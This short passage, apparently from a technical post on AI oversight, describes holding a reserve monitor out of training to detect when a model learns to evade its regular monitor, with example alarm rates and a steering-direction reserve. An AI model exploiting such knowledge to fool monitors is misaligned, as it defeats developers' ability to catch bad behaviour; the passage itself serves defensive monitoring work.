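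A developer can also keep one monitor in reserve, never using it in training or to choose between versions of the model. If alarms from the regular monitor fall from 3% of test runs to 0.1% while the reserve monitor's alarms stay at 3%, the model may have learned to evade the regular monitor without behaving better. A red-team steering direction could serve as the reserve if it detects the behaviour reasonably well, since it takes almost no storage and comes from a different procedure than a trained probe. Each time the developer retrains the model in response to one of the reserve monitor's alarms, that monitor becomes less reliable.
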